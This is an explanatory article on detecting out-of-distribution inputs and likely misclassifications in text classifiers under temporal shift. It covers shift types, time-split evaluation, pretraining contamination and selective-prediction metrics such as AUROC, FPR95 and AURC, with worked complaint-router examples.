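# Out-of-distribution detection for text classifiers under temporal shift: flagging likely errors and abstaining

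## What the detector has to flag

A text classifier assigns each incoming text one label from a fixed list, such as a topic for a news story or a department for a customer's complaint. Its developers train it on labelled texts from one period and then run it on later texts, on which it tends to make more mistakes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a family of methods for identifying incoming texts that come from a different distribution than the training data. Texts from the same distribution are in-distribution (ID). A system can use an OOD detector to withhold labels that are likely to be wrong, but this works only if the texts that look unfamiliar are also the ones the classifier gets wrong, which is not always the case.

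### Two ways to build the classifier

Most current text classifiers start from a language model, a neural network that has learned the regularities of language from a very large body of text. One option is a fine-tuned encoder such as BERT, which turns the whole text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. A small linear layer on top turns that vector into one raw score (a logit) per label. The softmax function then exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, giving probabilities that add up to one. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) trains the encoder and linear layer together on the labelled texts, which is the usual method.

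The other option needs no training on the task. The developer gives a large language model a prompt that contains the text and the list of labels, and reads off the probability of each label as the model's next output. Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, a benchmark of 22 datasets, sets the task up as a multiple-choice question and takes the answer with the highest probability. Label names often run to several tokens (words or pieces of words), and then the score of a label is a sum:

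log p(first token | prompt) + log p(second token | prompt, first token) + …

A softmax over these sums gives a probability for each label. Some developers first divide each sum by the number of tokens in the name, so that long names are not penalized for their length. *When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) warns that only the undivided sums yield the model's conditional distribution over the listed names, and that averaging is a heuristic.

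With either design, the largest probability can serve as a confidence score, a number meant to indicate how likely the label is to be correct. A fine-tuned encoder always exposes its logits, but Valdes Gonzalez points out that commercial interfaces to large models typically return only a label or the provider's own proxy for likelihood, which developers cannot compare across versions. Both designs divide all of the probability among the listed labels, so a text that fits none of them still receives a label.

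### How the data change

Write x for a text and y for its correct label. The data of any period follow a joint distribution, which factors as

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x)

where p(x) is the frequency with which each text arrives and p(y | x) is the probability that y is the right label for it. The same distribution also factors as p(y) p(x | y): the share of each label, times the way people write when that label applies. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, build their definitions on these two factorisations. Temporal shift, a change in the joint distribution between the training period and the period of use, can enter through any of the factors.

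In covariate shift, p(x) changes while p(y | x) stays the same. Biomedical abstracts are a recent example. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, tracked word use in more than 15 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024 and found that certain style words abruptly became more common after large language models appeared. They estimate that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts were processed with such a model. For a classifier that sorts abstracts by subject, this changes the wording of the inputs but presumably not the correct subject for a given abstract.

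In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus. Credit reporting accounted for 2.6% of its 2012 records (Poleg, *When Complaints Became Credit Reports*), 85% of complaints in 2024 (CFPB, 2025) and 88% in 2025 (Orrick, *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025*, 2026). Poleg cautions that the figures reflect the submission system as much as the underlying problems. The wording within each category has probably also changed over those thirteen years, so this is probably not pure label shift.

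Label shift can make a classifier wrong about texts that look ordinary. Suppose two labels were equally common in training and the classifier, correctly for that period, gives an ambiguous complaint a 40% chance of being about credit reporting and a 60% chance of being about debt collection. Later, credit reporting becomes nine times as common as debt collection. By Bayes' rule, the odds for the same complaint are now 0.4 × 9 to 0.6 × 1, or about an 86% chance of credit reporting, so the best label has changed from debt collection to credit reporting.

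Concept shift is a change in p(y | x) while p(x) stays the same, so the same texts arrive but call for different labels. A possible example is Google Flu Trends, a system that estimated flu activity from search queries. *DEEPLENS* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2013 the system missed the peak of the flu season by 140 percent, partly because it did not account for changes in users' search behaviour since 2012. The paper describes this only as a distribution shift. It is also concept shift if the same query came to indicate something different about the person who typed it, though the mix of queries probably changed too. Pure concept shift matters for detection because, when p(x) has not changed, any score that depends on the text alone has the same distribution before and after the shift, however good the score is.

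Finally, new classes can appear. *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) uses news as an example: journalists began to write about COVID-19 only after the outbreak of December 2019, and a topic classifier with an older list of topics would assign those stories to one of the topics on its list. In the notation above, p(y) rises from zero for a label that the classifier cannot output. This is easier to fix with a large model that scores listed options, because a developer can add a label without retraining, but somebody has to notice the new topic first.

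The names for these shifts are inconsistent and can mislead. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call label shift "prior probability shift", and complain that authors use one name for several things and several names for the same thing. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, and notes that a growing number of publications do the same. A paper with "concept drift" in its title may therefore contain no concept shift in the narrow sense.

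Moreno-Torres and colleagues considered simultaneous changes in both factors rarer than the pure forms and impossible to solve. Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, hold that the forms of drift rarely occur in isolation. In their data, titles and abstracts of scientific preprints from 2000 to 2025, the mix of subjects and the terminology change together. The later view is easier to believe for text gathered over years. The pure forms remain useful because each has a different effect on what a score can detect.

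### Background shift and semantic shift

Research on text also distinguishes background features from semantic features, following *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021). The paper assumes that a text's features split into these two independent parts. Background features have the same distribution whatever the label, and include style, source and topic where these have no bearing on the label. Semantic features vary with the label. In a sentiment task, they are the words of praise and blame.

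Background shift is a change in the first part. For example, IMDB film reviews and GoodReads book reviews share words such as "best" and "beautifully", but differ in how often they use "movie" and "book". Semantic shift is a change in the second part. In practice it mostly means unseen classes, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. The two shifts often happen together, so the paper classifies each pair of datasets by the more prominent one.

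Background shift is thus a kind of covariate shift in which the features that changed were never informative about the label. Song and colleagues treat semantic shift as the textual counterpart of concept shift, which seems too loose. Semantic shift brings new kinds of text, such as a request for meal vouchers sent to the booking system, whereas concept shift gives new labels to familiar kinds of text. Neither background shift nor semantic shift covers concept shift well, so testing a detector only on those two will not show how it performs under concept shift.

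### Three tasks that share a vocabulary

OOD detection in the strict sense is determining whether a text came from the training distribution. Error detection means determining whether the classifier's label for a text is wrong, which in practice is done by ranking texts by how likely their labels are to be wrong. Drift detection is determining whether a stream of texts has changed as a whole.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas et al., 2022) precisely distinguishes OOD detection from error detection. It defines the scope of a classifier f as the set of inputs that f classifies correctly, and a perfect error detector flags everything outside that set. Replacing f with a better classifier changes the set of errors, but the training distribution, and therefore the set of OOD inputs, stays the same.

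They also argue that OOD is the less definite of the two notions. In their example, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%, as they brightened a set of test images in steps, and nothing in the data marks the step at which the images became OOD. The same problem arises with text over time. An evaluator can call everything after January 2020 out-of-distribution, or everything after June, and the detector's results will depend on that choice, even though the chosen date has no effect on which labels are wrong.

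Drift detection assesses a batch or a period rather than individual messages. It has its own literature; *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (2023), a systematic review, selected 48 papers on text streams alone. The complaints data show why it needs separate treatment. When credit reporting goes from a small minority of complaints to most of them, the stream has clearly changed, yet each complaint might pass for one from the training period.

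People still confuse the tasks, partly because the same score can be used for all of them. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), who work on runway detection for landing aircraft, observe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that OOD detectors and error detectors use overlapping methods and differ mainly in objective and evaluation. The confusion goes both ways. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that many OOD detectors treat a classifier's uncertainty as if it were evidence that an input is OOD.

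An input can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the classifier can label it correctly or incorrectly, which gives four cases. To illustrate them, we can imagine a complaint router with training data that end in 2019 and the labels credit reporting, debt collection, credit card and money transfer.

| | The router's label is right | The router's label is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar text** | "There is a loan on my credit report that I never took out." Router: credit reporting. | "A collector keeps phoning about a credit card I paid off in March." Router: credit card. Correct: debt collection. |
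| **Unfamiliar text** | "ngl my credit report is cooked, some random loan on there that isnt mine" Router: credit reporting. | "My pandemic relief card came in a plain envelope and the PIN does not work." Router: credit card. Correct: nothing on the list. |

An error detector should flag the right-hand column, and a strict OOD detector should flag the bottom row. Both give the same result for the relief card and the ordinary credit-report complaint. A perfect OOD detector raises a false alarm on the slang message, so the operator loses a correct answer. It also misses the error on the debt-collection message, which looks familiar. Guérin and colleagues regard such errors as the dangerous ones in safety-critical use.

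The number of messages in each cell depends on the kind of shift. Background shift tends to fill the bottom row with texts that the router may still handle well. New classes leave the bottom left cell empty because a classifier cannot be correct about a class it has no label for, as Guérin and colleagues note. Concept shift adds errors to the top right cell, where the texts look familiar and so cannot be flagged as unfamiliar.

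Some work on temporal OOD detection has yet another aim. *T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026), a method for images with captions, is designed to keep accepting inputs from known classes as their appearance drifts over the years, and to reject only new classes.

### Abstaining, escalating, and two numbers to judge them by

Once each text has a score, the system needs a rule for acting on it. The system abstains when it withholds the classifier's label for a text, and escalates when it passes that text on to a person or another model. It can abstain without escalating, for instance by leaving the text unsorted.

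In the usual formulation, which *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets out for language models, a classifier is paired with a selector that compares a suspicion score with a threshold. The system answers when the score is at or below the threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of texts that the system answers. Selective risk is the average loss on those texts, which equals their error rate if the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) writes selective risk as the loss on answered texts, averaged over all texts, divided by coverage.

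*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) credits the framework to El-Yaniv and Wiener, who asked in 2010 how much coverage a system must give up to reach a target accuracy. Geifman and El-Yaniv extended it to deep neural networks in 2017, using the largest softmax probability as the confidence score.

Suppose 1,000 complaints arrive and the router would mislabel 120 of them, an error rate of 12%. It abstains on the 200 with the most suspicious scores, so coverage is 80%. If 80 of the errors are among those 200, then 40 remain among the 800 answered complaints, and selective risk is 5%. If the router had picked the 200 at random, it would on average have caught 24 errors and left 96, and the risk would still be 12%. Suppose instead that the score measures unfamiliarity and the router abstains on 200 slangy messages, of which it would have mislabelled only 10. That leaves 110 errors among 800 answers,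 a selective risk of 13.75%, which is higher than the 12% from answering everything.

Selective risk excludes the 200 abstained complaints. If the operator escalates them to a clerk who mislabels some, those mistakes count toward the whole service's error rate but don't change the router's selective risk.

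## Measuring how a classifier's accuracy changes with time

Developers usually estimate a classifier's accuracy by shuffling the labelled texts, training on most of them and testing on the rest, which gives both sets the same mixture of dates. If the complaint router's data run from 2012 to 2025, most test complaints about pandemic relief cards will closely resemble complaints in the training set, so the router will score well on a subject that it could not have learned about before 2020. The resulting figure is a fair estimate of accuracy on further complaints from 2012 to 2025, but a poor guide to accuracy in 2026, when the router will be in use.

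### Splitting by date

To measure the effect of time, a developer sorts the texts by date, trains a classifier on those before a cut-off and tests it on each later period separately. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark that does this with five dated datasets, mainly using one fixed cut-off for each. Repeating the process with many cut-offs produces a table of scores that Holzinger and Colletti call a temporal drift matrix. Entry M(i, j) is the score of a classifier trained on texts up to period i and tested on period j. The diagonal entries, where i = j, require unseen test texts from a period also used for training, so Holzinger and Colletti set aside 30% of every period before training any classifier.

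The accuracies below, in percent, are invented. Each row shows a version of the complaint router trained on complaints from a single year, and all versions were trained on the same number of complaints.

| Trained on | Tested on 2018 | Tested on 2020 | Tested on 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2018** | 92 | 88 | 84 |
| **2020** | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| **2022** | 89 | 89 | 88 |

Entries to the right of the diagonal are accuracies on years after the training year, and entries to the left are accuracies on years before it. Holzinger and Colletti define decay as the average of the diagonal minus the average of all the entries to its right. Here that is 90 − 86.3, or 3.7 points. They also average the entries at each distance from the diagonal to show how accuracy changes as the classifier ages. Here accuracy is 90% on the classifier's own year, 87.5% after two years and 84% after four.

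These numbers depend on how the texts are split and dated. Holzinger and Colletti train each classifier on everything up to the cut-off, as an operator who retrains regularly would, but this gives later classifiers more training data. Training each classifier on a single period, with the same amount of data each time, isolates the effect of age. Each text should be dated by when the classifier would have received it. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) note in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* that one Wild-Time dataset dates scientific preprints by their latest update, so a 2009 paper revised in 2015 counts as a 2015 text. That probably makes the periods look more alike than they were. Near-duplicates, such as a complaint that a customer sent twice, should be kept together in either the training data or the test data.

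### Separating drift from harder data

In the table, the 2018 router scores 92% on its own year and 84% on 2022. Some of that loss may have nothing to do with the router's age. Complaints from 2022 might be shorter or vaguer, or fall more often into categories that are easy to confuse, and then any router would do worse on them. A classifier trained on the later period shows how much worse. The 2022 router scores 88% on 2022, so the loss divides as

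92 − 84 = (92 − 88) + (88 − 84)

About 4 points of the lost accuracy come from harder data and about 4 from drift. Retraining on 2022 complaints would recover the points lost to drift. The errors caused by harder data would remain, and the operator could only catch them by abstaining.

The total loss compares scores along a row of the matrix, and drift compares scores within a column. Liu, Han and Huang (2025), in *Examining and Adapting Time for Multilingual Classification via Mixture of Temporal Experts*, measure the effect of time within columns, as the score of a classifier trained on period i and tested on period j, minus the score of one trained and tested on period j. Holzinger and Colletti measure decay along rows, and their measure can be negative. In their one image task, telling male from female pupils in school portraits, a network trained through 1978 scored 85.9% on portraits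 from 1978 and averaged 91.4% on later years, presumably because the later portraits were easier to classify.

The division depends on a fair comparison classifier. If the 2022 router had fewer labelled complaints to learn from, its 88% would be too low and the drift estimate too small. Training on everything up to the cut-off has the opposite bias. Liu and colleagues avoid both biases by reducing every period to the size of the smallest. Both classifiers should also be tested on the same, sufficiently large set of texts. With 1,000 test complaints, the standard error of the difference between 84% and 88% is about 1.5 points if the two results are treated as independent, so the drift could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 7 points. The comparison classifier needs labels from the later period, so drift can only be measured retrospectively.

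### How much classifiers lose

In Wild-Time, Yao and colleagues tested fine-tuned encoders on two text tasks. On headlines from the news site HuffPost, sorted into 11 categories, accuracy fell from 79.4% on the training years up to 2015 to 70.4% on later years. On titles from arXiv, a repository of scientific preprints, sorted into 172 categories, it fell from 53.8% to 45.9%. They also tried 13 training methods, most of them meant to make models robust to shift, and none was consistently better than ordinary training. They included a dataset only if performance on it dropped substantially, so their results cannot show how common such drops are. Their abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the six tasks in their main results average about 11.5 points. Holzinger and Colletti repeat the 20% for the arXiv task, where the drop was 7.8 points.

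For detectors of AI-written text, the date of a text can settle its correct label. Ren, Raghavan and Garg (2026), in *Hitting a Moving Target*, trained detectors as if language models had come into wide use just after 2010. They had a language model rewrite arXiv abstracts from 2010, then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small encoder, to tell the original sentences from the rewritten ones. They tested it on abstracts from 2010 to 2020, practically all written by people. The detector recognised 85.9% of the human sentences from 2010 but only 73.4% of those from 2020. An established method for estimating the share of AI-written sentences in a collection, also trained on 2010 data, gave an estimate of 2.3% for human sentences from 2010 and 15.1% for those from 2020.

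Most of this loss seems to come from drift. Ren and colleagues also trained detectors on text from the test year, using known AI rewrites and an unlabelled mixture of human and AI text. Such a detector correctly classified 90.2% of human sentences in 2010 and 89.8% in 2020, so the later sentences were not inherently much harder to classify. The comparison is imperfect because this detector was trained by a different method and was less accurate on AI-written text. The example also shows why a developer should fill in a matrix for each label as well as one for overall accuracy. The errors here were human sentences classified as AI-written, and an average over both labels would have partly hidden them.

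Liu and colleagues found smaller losses on reviews from the consumer site Trustpilot, labeled by star rating. They divided the reviews in each language into four periods. A classifier trained on the first period did more than 3% worse than one trained on the last in English, French and Danish. This is a noticeable loss for the English and French reviews, which span only 2011 to 2014.

Thomas and colleagues isolated the age of the training data in another way, by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to assign software vulnerabilities to their root causes. In each comparison, they drew the same number of training examples either from all earlier years or only from the most recent one, then tested the model on the following year. Recent examples gave higher mean accuracy for every test year from 2022 to 2025 and every number of examples they tried, by 2.63 percentage points on average.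 The test texts were the same in each comparison, so harder test texts cannot explain the difference.

Holzinger and Colletti tested whether some kinds of model degrade more over time than others. For text, they trained small networks on the output of RoBERTa, a pretrained encoder whose weights they left unchanged. One task was to predict the star rating of Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023 as a number, scored by squared error with each of the five ratings weighted equally. The error of one recurrent network, which reads a review word by word, rose from about 0.70 on reviews from its training period to 0.82 on later ones. The error of simpler networks, which average the word vectors and ignore word order, rose from about 0.76 to 0.84.

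Holzinger and Colletti conclude from results like these that the models that fit their training period best also degrade fastest, and that developers should not choose a model by its accuracy at training time alone. Their figures support the claim about the rate of decay better than the advice. Averaged over all cut-offs, every recurrent network had a lower error on future reviews than every network that ignored word order. This ranking reversed for classifiers trained only on the first half of 2014, the earliest cut-off. A developer who picked the model with the smallest decay would have picked one of the less accurate ones, so accuracy on future periods is the better criterion.

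### Where there was little loss, or none

Performance fell much less on the arXiv task in *Drift Happens* than on the one in Wild-Time. Holzinger and Colletti sorted their preprints into seven large subject categories by title and abstract. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which for each category is the probability that a paper in it scores higher than a paper outside it. Each family of networks trained on RoBERTa's output started at an AUC of 97% to 98% and lost 2.7 to 3.4 points. Classifiers trained on data through 2024 lost 0.1 to 1.1 points on papers from 2025.

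Even the 3-point difference may be mostly due to the later data being harder to classify. The transformer networks trained on data through 2016 scored 98.7% on 2016 and averaged 96.5% on the following nine years. Those trained through 2024 scored 96.4% to 96.5% on 2024. Eight more years of training data therefore hardly improved accuracy, although the comparison is rough because it sets a nine-year average against a single year.

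Several things could explain the difference from Wild-Time's 7.8 points. Seven broad subjects are easier to tell apart than 172 categories, and an abstract contains more clues than a title. The difference may also come from the measure. AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks papers, so a classifier can lose accuracy without losing any AUC if it ranks papers as well as before but its decision threshold is now in the wrong place. A small loss of AUC is therefore weak evidence that a deployed classifier will keep its accuracy.

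Scores can also rise on later texts. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, a large model from OpenAI, on dated tasks without further training. On later texts, both versions were worse at matching citations to scientific papers but better at answering questions about news articles from 2007 to 2020. The articles all predate the model, so the improvement does not come from a change between training and use. The same group tested 19 open models on 12 dated datasets, including patents, biomedical abstracts and arXiv titles, to see which past scores best predict the next one. Using the previous year's score as the forecast gave an average error of 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.1 for the average of all earlier years.

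The choice of forecast can change which model looks best. On the arXiv titles from Wild-Time, forecasts based on the average of past years ranked a 70-billion-parameter Llama model first for all 11 test years, but a Qwen model was the best in 10 of them. An operator choosing a classifier for next year should therefore give more weight to the latest test period than to a pooled score.

### Loss towards the future and towards the past

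A matrix of single-period classifiers also shows whether classifiers lose more accuracy on later or earlier data. In the invented table, the 2018 router scores 4 points below the 2022 router on 2022 data, while the 2022 router scores 3 points below the 2018 router on 2018 data.

Thomas and colleagues found this asymmetry in language models. They used three collections of web text that begin in 2013 and end between 2022 and 2025. For every year of each collection they trained a new model with 411 million parameters, always on the same amount of text. They then computed

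ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

where L(s, t) is the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. Subtracting L(t, t) removes the difficulty of the test year, as the later-trained router did above. The excess loss grew smoothly with the number of years between s and t, and it grew faster when the training year came first.

One likely reason is that a web crawl from 2020 still contains many pages written in 2013, while a crawl from 2013 can't contain pages written in 2020. The collections also changed for reasons unrelated to language, most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three, widened its coverage of websites. These models predict text and assign no labels, so classifiers may not show the same asymmetry. Still, the result suggests that a developer who trains on recent texts and tests on older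 ones, perhaps because the older ones already have labels, will tend to underestimate how much accuracy the classifier will lose on future texts.

### When the pretrained model has already seen the future

A time-ordered split controls the dates of the labelled texts but not the dates of the pretraining text. Holzinger and Colletti train a classifier on preprints up to 2000, but its encoder, RoBERTa, came out in 2019 and learned from text written many years after those preprints. They attribute the small losses in accuracy on arXiv to this, since the encoder had already learned the vocabulary of later papers during pretraining.

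Such a test measures only the effect of aging labels, because the encoder is already up to date. In use, the encoder ages too, since every new text is newer than it is. Comparing the old router with one trained later does not remove the problem. If both routers share an encoder pretrained on text from 2022, the old router has an advantage that it would not have had in 2018, and the 4-point gap underestimates the drift.

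Pretraining data that overlaps the test period is a bigger problem for large prompted models. Without task training, their only cut-off is the end of their pretraining data, so a test on texts from 2015 does not measure their accuracy on future texts. The pretraining data may also contain the test labels, since arXiv shows a paper's category on the same page as its abstract.

The simplest way to check whether a model could have seen the test text in training is to compare dates. A model cannot have learned from text written after its release, so later periods are safe to test on as long as the operator uses a fixed version. The developer's stated cut-off is less reliable. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that a model's effective cut-off varies widely from one data source to another.

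The next step is to repeat the analysis on the safe periods alone. Thomas and colleagues did this with LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems sorted by release month. Over all months, forecasting from the latest score had 45.1% less error than forecasting from the historical average. The reduction was 49.4% when they tested only on months after each model's cut-off, and 39.0% when they also removed earlier months from the history. Contamination was therefore not the main source of the reduction.

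A sudden fall in accuracy at the cut-off suggests contamination but does not prove it. Zhang and Stadie (2026) found that the decline after a cut-off depends on how the benchmark was built. Comparing two encoders is more informative. Suppose a developer trains two routers on the same complaints from 2018, one using an encoder from 2019 and the other using one from 2023. The first router's accuracy falls from 90% on 2018 complaints to 81% on 2022 complaints, and the second's falls from 92% to 89%. The newer encoder is better in general, by 2 points on the 2018 complaints, but its lead grows to 8 points on the 2022 complaints. The extra 6 points probably come largely from its exposure to later text, although a newer encoder may also handle unfamiliar wording better for other reasons. The older encoder's 9-point fall is the more realistic estimate of what will happen to a router deployed today.

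Pretraining a model from scratch on dated text gives much more control over its training data. Thomas and colleagues did this for each year of their web collections. Each model needed about 8.2 billion tokens from a single year, which is more than most developers of a text classifier can collect.

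## Testing a detector: the labels and the measures

An evaluator tests a detector by running it on texts whose status is known and checking which ones it flags. The positive label can mean "from a later period" or "misclassified", and the result depends on which meaning the evaluator chooses. A detector that perfectly identifies texts from a later period can be nearly useless for finding misclassified ones.

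### Later texts or wrong labels

Suppose the complaint router receives 1,000 complaints from its training period and 1,000 from a later one, and mislabels 80 of the old complaints and 160 of the new ones. A detector that perfectly separates the two periods flags all 1,000 new complaints and none of the old ones.

| | Positive means "later period" | Positive means "misclassified" |
|---|---|---|
| **Positives in the test** | 1,000 | 240 |
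| **Positives that the detector flags** | 1,000 (100%) | 160 (67%) |
| **Share of flags that are right (precision)** | 100% | 16% |
| **AUROC** | 1.0 | 0.59 |

AUROC is another name for AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen negative. Ties count as half, so guessing gives 0.5. This detector has only two scores, flagged and not flagged. It flags 66.67% of the errors and 47.73% of the correctly labelled complaints (840 of 1,760), so its error AUROC is

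0.5 + (0.6667 − 0.4773) / 2 ≈ 0.59

The pooled error AUROC of 0.59 overstates how well the detector finds errors. The detector gives every complaint within a period the same score, so its error AUROC within either period is 0.5. The pooled figure is higher only because the router makes more mistakes on new complaints. Once the router is in use, all complaints are new, so the detector flags every one. Conversely, a perfect error detector, which flags the 240 errors and nothing else, has an AUROC of only 0.54 for identifying complaints from the later period.

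The right label depends on what the operator will do with a flag. An operator looking for new topics to add to the router's list wants to tell new texts from old ones, and flags on ordinary mistakes would get in the way. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) treated detecting mistakes and detecting OOD inputs as separate problems. *A noisy elephant in the room* (2024) calls for the same separation in image classification and finds that most existing methods confound mistakes with OOD inputs.

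When a detector is used for abstaining, the positive label should be "misclassified". *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) objects that the usual OOD test counts misclassified images from the training classes as inputs the detector should accept. In the example above, that test would count flagging any of the 80 old errors as a false alarm.

The two labels also differ in real data. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested detectors of malicious Android apps month by month. One method, CADE, flags apps that lie far from the centre of every known class, on the assumption that errors lie far out, but the errors were concentrated at distances typical of the training data.

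### AUROC and FPR95

Suppose an evaluator ranks ten texts from the one the router is most confident about to the one it is least confident about, and the router has mislabelled those in places 4, 8 and 10. To calculate the error AUROC, the evaluator pairs every error with every correctly labelled text:

AUROC = (pairs in which the error is more suspect + ½ × tied pairs) / (errors × correct texts)

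The 3 errors and 7 correct texts form 3 × 7 = 21 pairs. The error in place 4 is more suspect than the 3 correct texts above it, the error in place 8 is more suspect than 6 correct texts, and the error in place 10 is more suspect than all 7. The AUROC is therefore (3 + 6 + 7)/21 = 16/21, or about 0.76.

The false positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95), which *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019) lists among the common measures for OOD detection, is the share of negatives that a detector flags when its threshold is just loose enough to catch 95% of the positives:

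FPR95 = flagged negatives / all negatives, at the threshold that catches 95% of positives

To catch 95% of three errors, the detector has to catch all three. It must therefore flag everything from place 4 down, including 4 of the 7 correct texts, so FPR95 is 4/7, or 57%. This result depends almost entirely on the error in place 4. If that error were in place 7, FPR95 would be 1/7, or 14%. A few wrong labels in the test data can therefore change FPR95 greatly.

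Papers also differ in which class they treat as positive. If the correct texts are the positives, the detector has to accept all seven of them, so it accepts places 1 to 9 and lets through 2 of the 3 errors. FPR95 is then 67% for the same ranking. AUROC stays the same if the evaluator swaps the classes and reverses the score.

Hendrycks and Gimpel also reported the area under the precision-recall curve. For a random ranking, this area is about equal to the share of positives. If errors are the positives, that share is 8% in the old period of the router example and 16% in the new one, so the area could rise over time even if the detector did not improve. AUROC has the same baseline in every period, but for that reason it does not measure how many errors will reach the user.

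### The risk-coverage curve

The risk-coverage curve shows how many errors remain at each level of abstention. The evaluator starts with the most confident text, adds the others one at a time, and calculates the risk after each addition. Write e₁, e₂, … for the texts in order of confidence, with e = 1 for an error and 0 for a correct label, and N for the number of texts. After k texts, coverage is k/N and

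selective risk Rₖ = (e₁ + … + eₖ) / k

generalised risk Gₖ = (e₁ + … + eₖ) / N

Selective risk covers only the answered texts, whereas generalised risk is the chance that any incoming text gets both an answer and a wrong label. For the ten texts:

| Coverage | Errors answered | Selective risk | Generalised risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | 1 | 1/4 | 1/10 |
| 70% | 1 | 1/7 | 1/10 |
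| 80% | 2 | 2/8 | 2/10 |
| 100% | 3 | 3/10 | 3/10 |

As coverage rises from 40% to 70%, the router answers three more texts, all correctly. Selective risk falls because the same error makes up a smaller share of the answers, while generalised risk does not change.

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises the selective risk over all coverages. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates it as a simple average:

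AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

For the ten texts this is about 0.153. A random ranking would average 0.3, the router's overall error rate, and lower is better.

AUGRC is the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage. Joining the ten points with straight lines, starting from zero, gives 0.095. The area can also be calculated from the classifier's accuracy a and the error AUROC. Each error adds to generalised risk at every coverage beyond its own place, so its contribution is proportional to the number of texts ranked as less confident. On average, these include half of the other errors and a share 1 − AUROC of the correct texts. Hence

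AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a × (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

With a = 0.7 and AUROC = 16/21, the first term is 0.05 and the second is 0.045. A perfect ranking would remove the first term, but reducing the second requires a more accurate classifier.

### Testing on every source of error

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) proposed AURC as a standard for error detection in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. They found that several lines of research claimed to detect a classifier's failures but tested for different things. OOD papers tested only on unseen classes and labeled outliers as the positives, while papers on misclassification tested almost entirely on data like the training data. A classifier in use will meet ordinary hard cases, familiar classes with a new appearance, and new classes, so they argue that a score meant to catch its failures should be tested on all three,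 with "misclassified" as the positive label.

They also argue for judging the score and the classifier together, because some scores require a change in training, which changes the errors that the score has to detect. A method could raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the added errors were easy to detect. In one of their comparisons, ConfidNet had a higher error AUROC than a method based on dropout, which averages predictions over random variations of the network. But the dropout method had a better AURC because it also made the classifier more accurate, leaving fewer errors to catch.

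The tests used images with held-out subtypes of known classes, artificial corruptions and new classes. Methods designed for OOD detection had an advantage only under new-class shift, which the usual OOD tests would not have revealed. These results may not carry over to text, since blurring a photograph has no close equivalent in a complaint, but the case for using the failure label does not depend on the kind of data.

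For temporal shift, a random sample of later complaints contains the sources of error in their natural proportions, and the evaluator should keep all of them. Jaeger and colleagues removed misclassified images of known classes from their new-class tests to focus on the new classes, but an operator cannot remove such errors from incoming complaints. Counting errors on new topics separately is still useful, because only those errors call for a new label.

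A test that combines familiar and unfamiliar inputs still requires a choice of label. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) evaluates both together on images, but counts every accepted OOD input as a failure. This is reasonable when the OOD inputs belong to no known class. If "OOD" meant "later" in the router example, this rule would count 840 correct answers as errors.

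### The case against AURC

Two years after recommending AURC, three of the four researchers behind that recommendation joined a paper arguing against it. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, object that AURC gives far too much weight to the most confident errors. An error in place t raises the selective risk at every later step, by 1/t at first and by less as more answers come in. Its contribution to AURC is

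(1/N) × (1/t + 1/(t+1) + … + 1/N)

Among 1,000 texts ranked by confidence, highest first, an error in first place adds about 11 times as much to AURC as an error in place 500, but only about twice as much to AUGRC.

A better system can therefore have a worse AURC. Suppose two routers each mislabel three of ten texts. When the texts are ranked from most to least confident, router A's errors are in places 1, 9 and 10, and router B's are in places 5, 6 and 7.

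| | Router A | Router B |
|---|---|---|
| **Error AUROC (higher is better)** | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| **AURC (lower is better)** | 0.324 | 0.197 |
| **AUGRC (lower is better)** | 0.115 | 0.135 |
| **Selective risk at 40% coverage** | 25% | 0% |
| **Selective risk at 80% coverage** | 12.5% | 37.5% |

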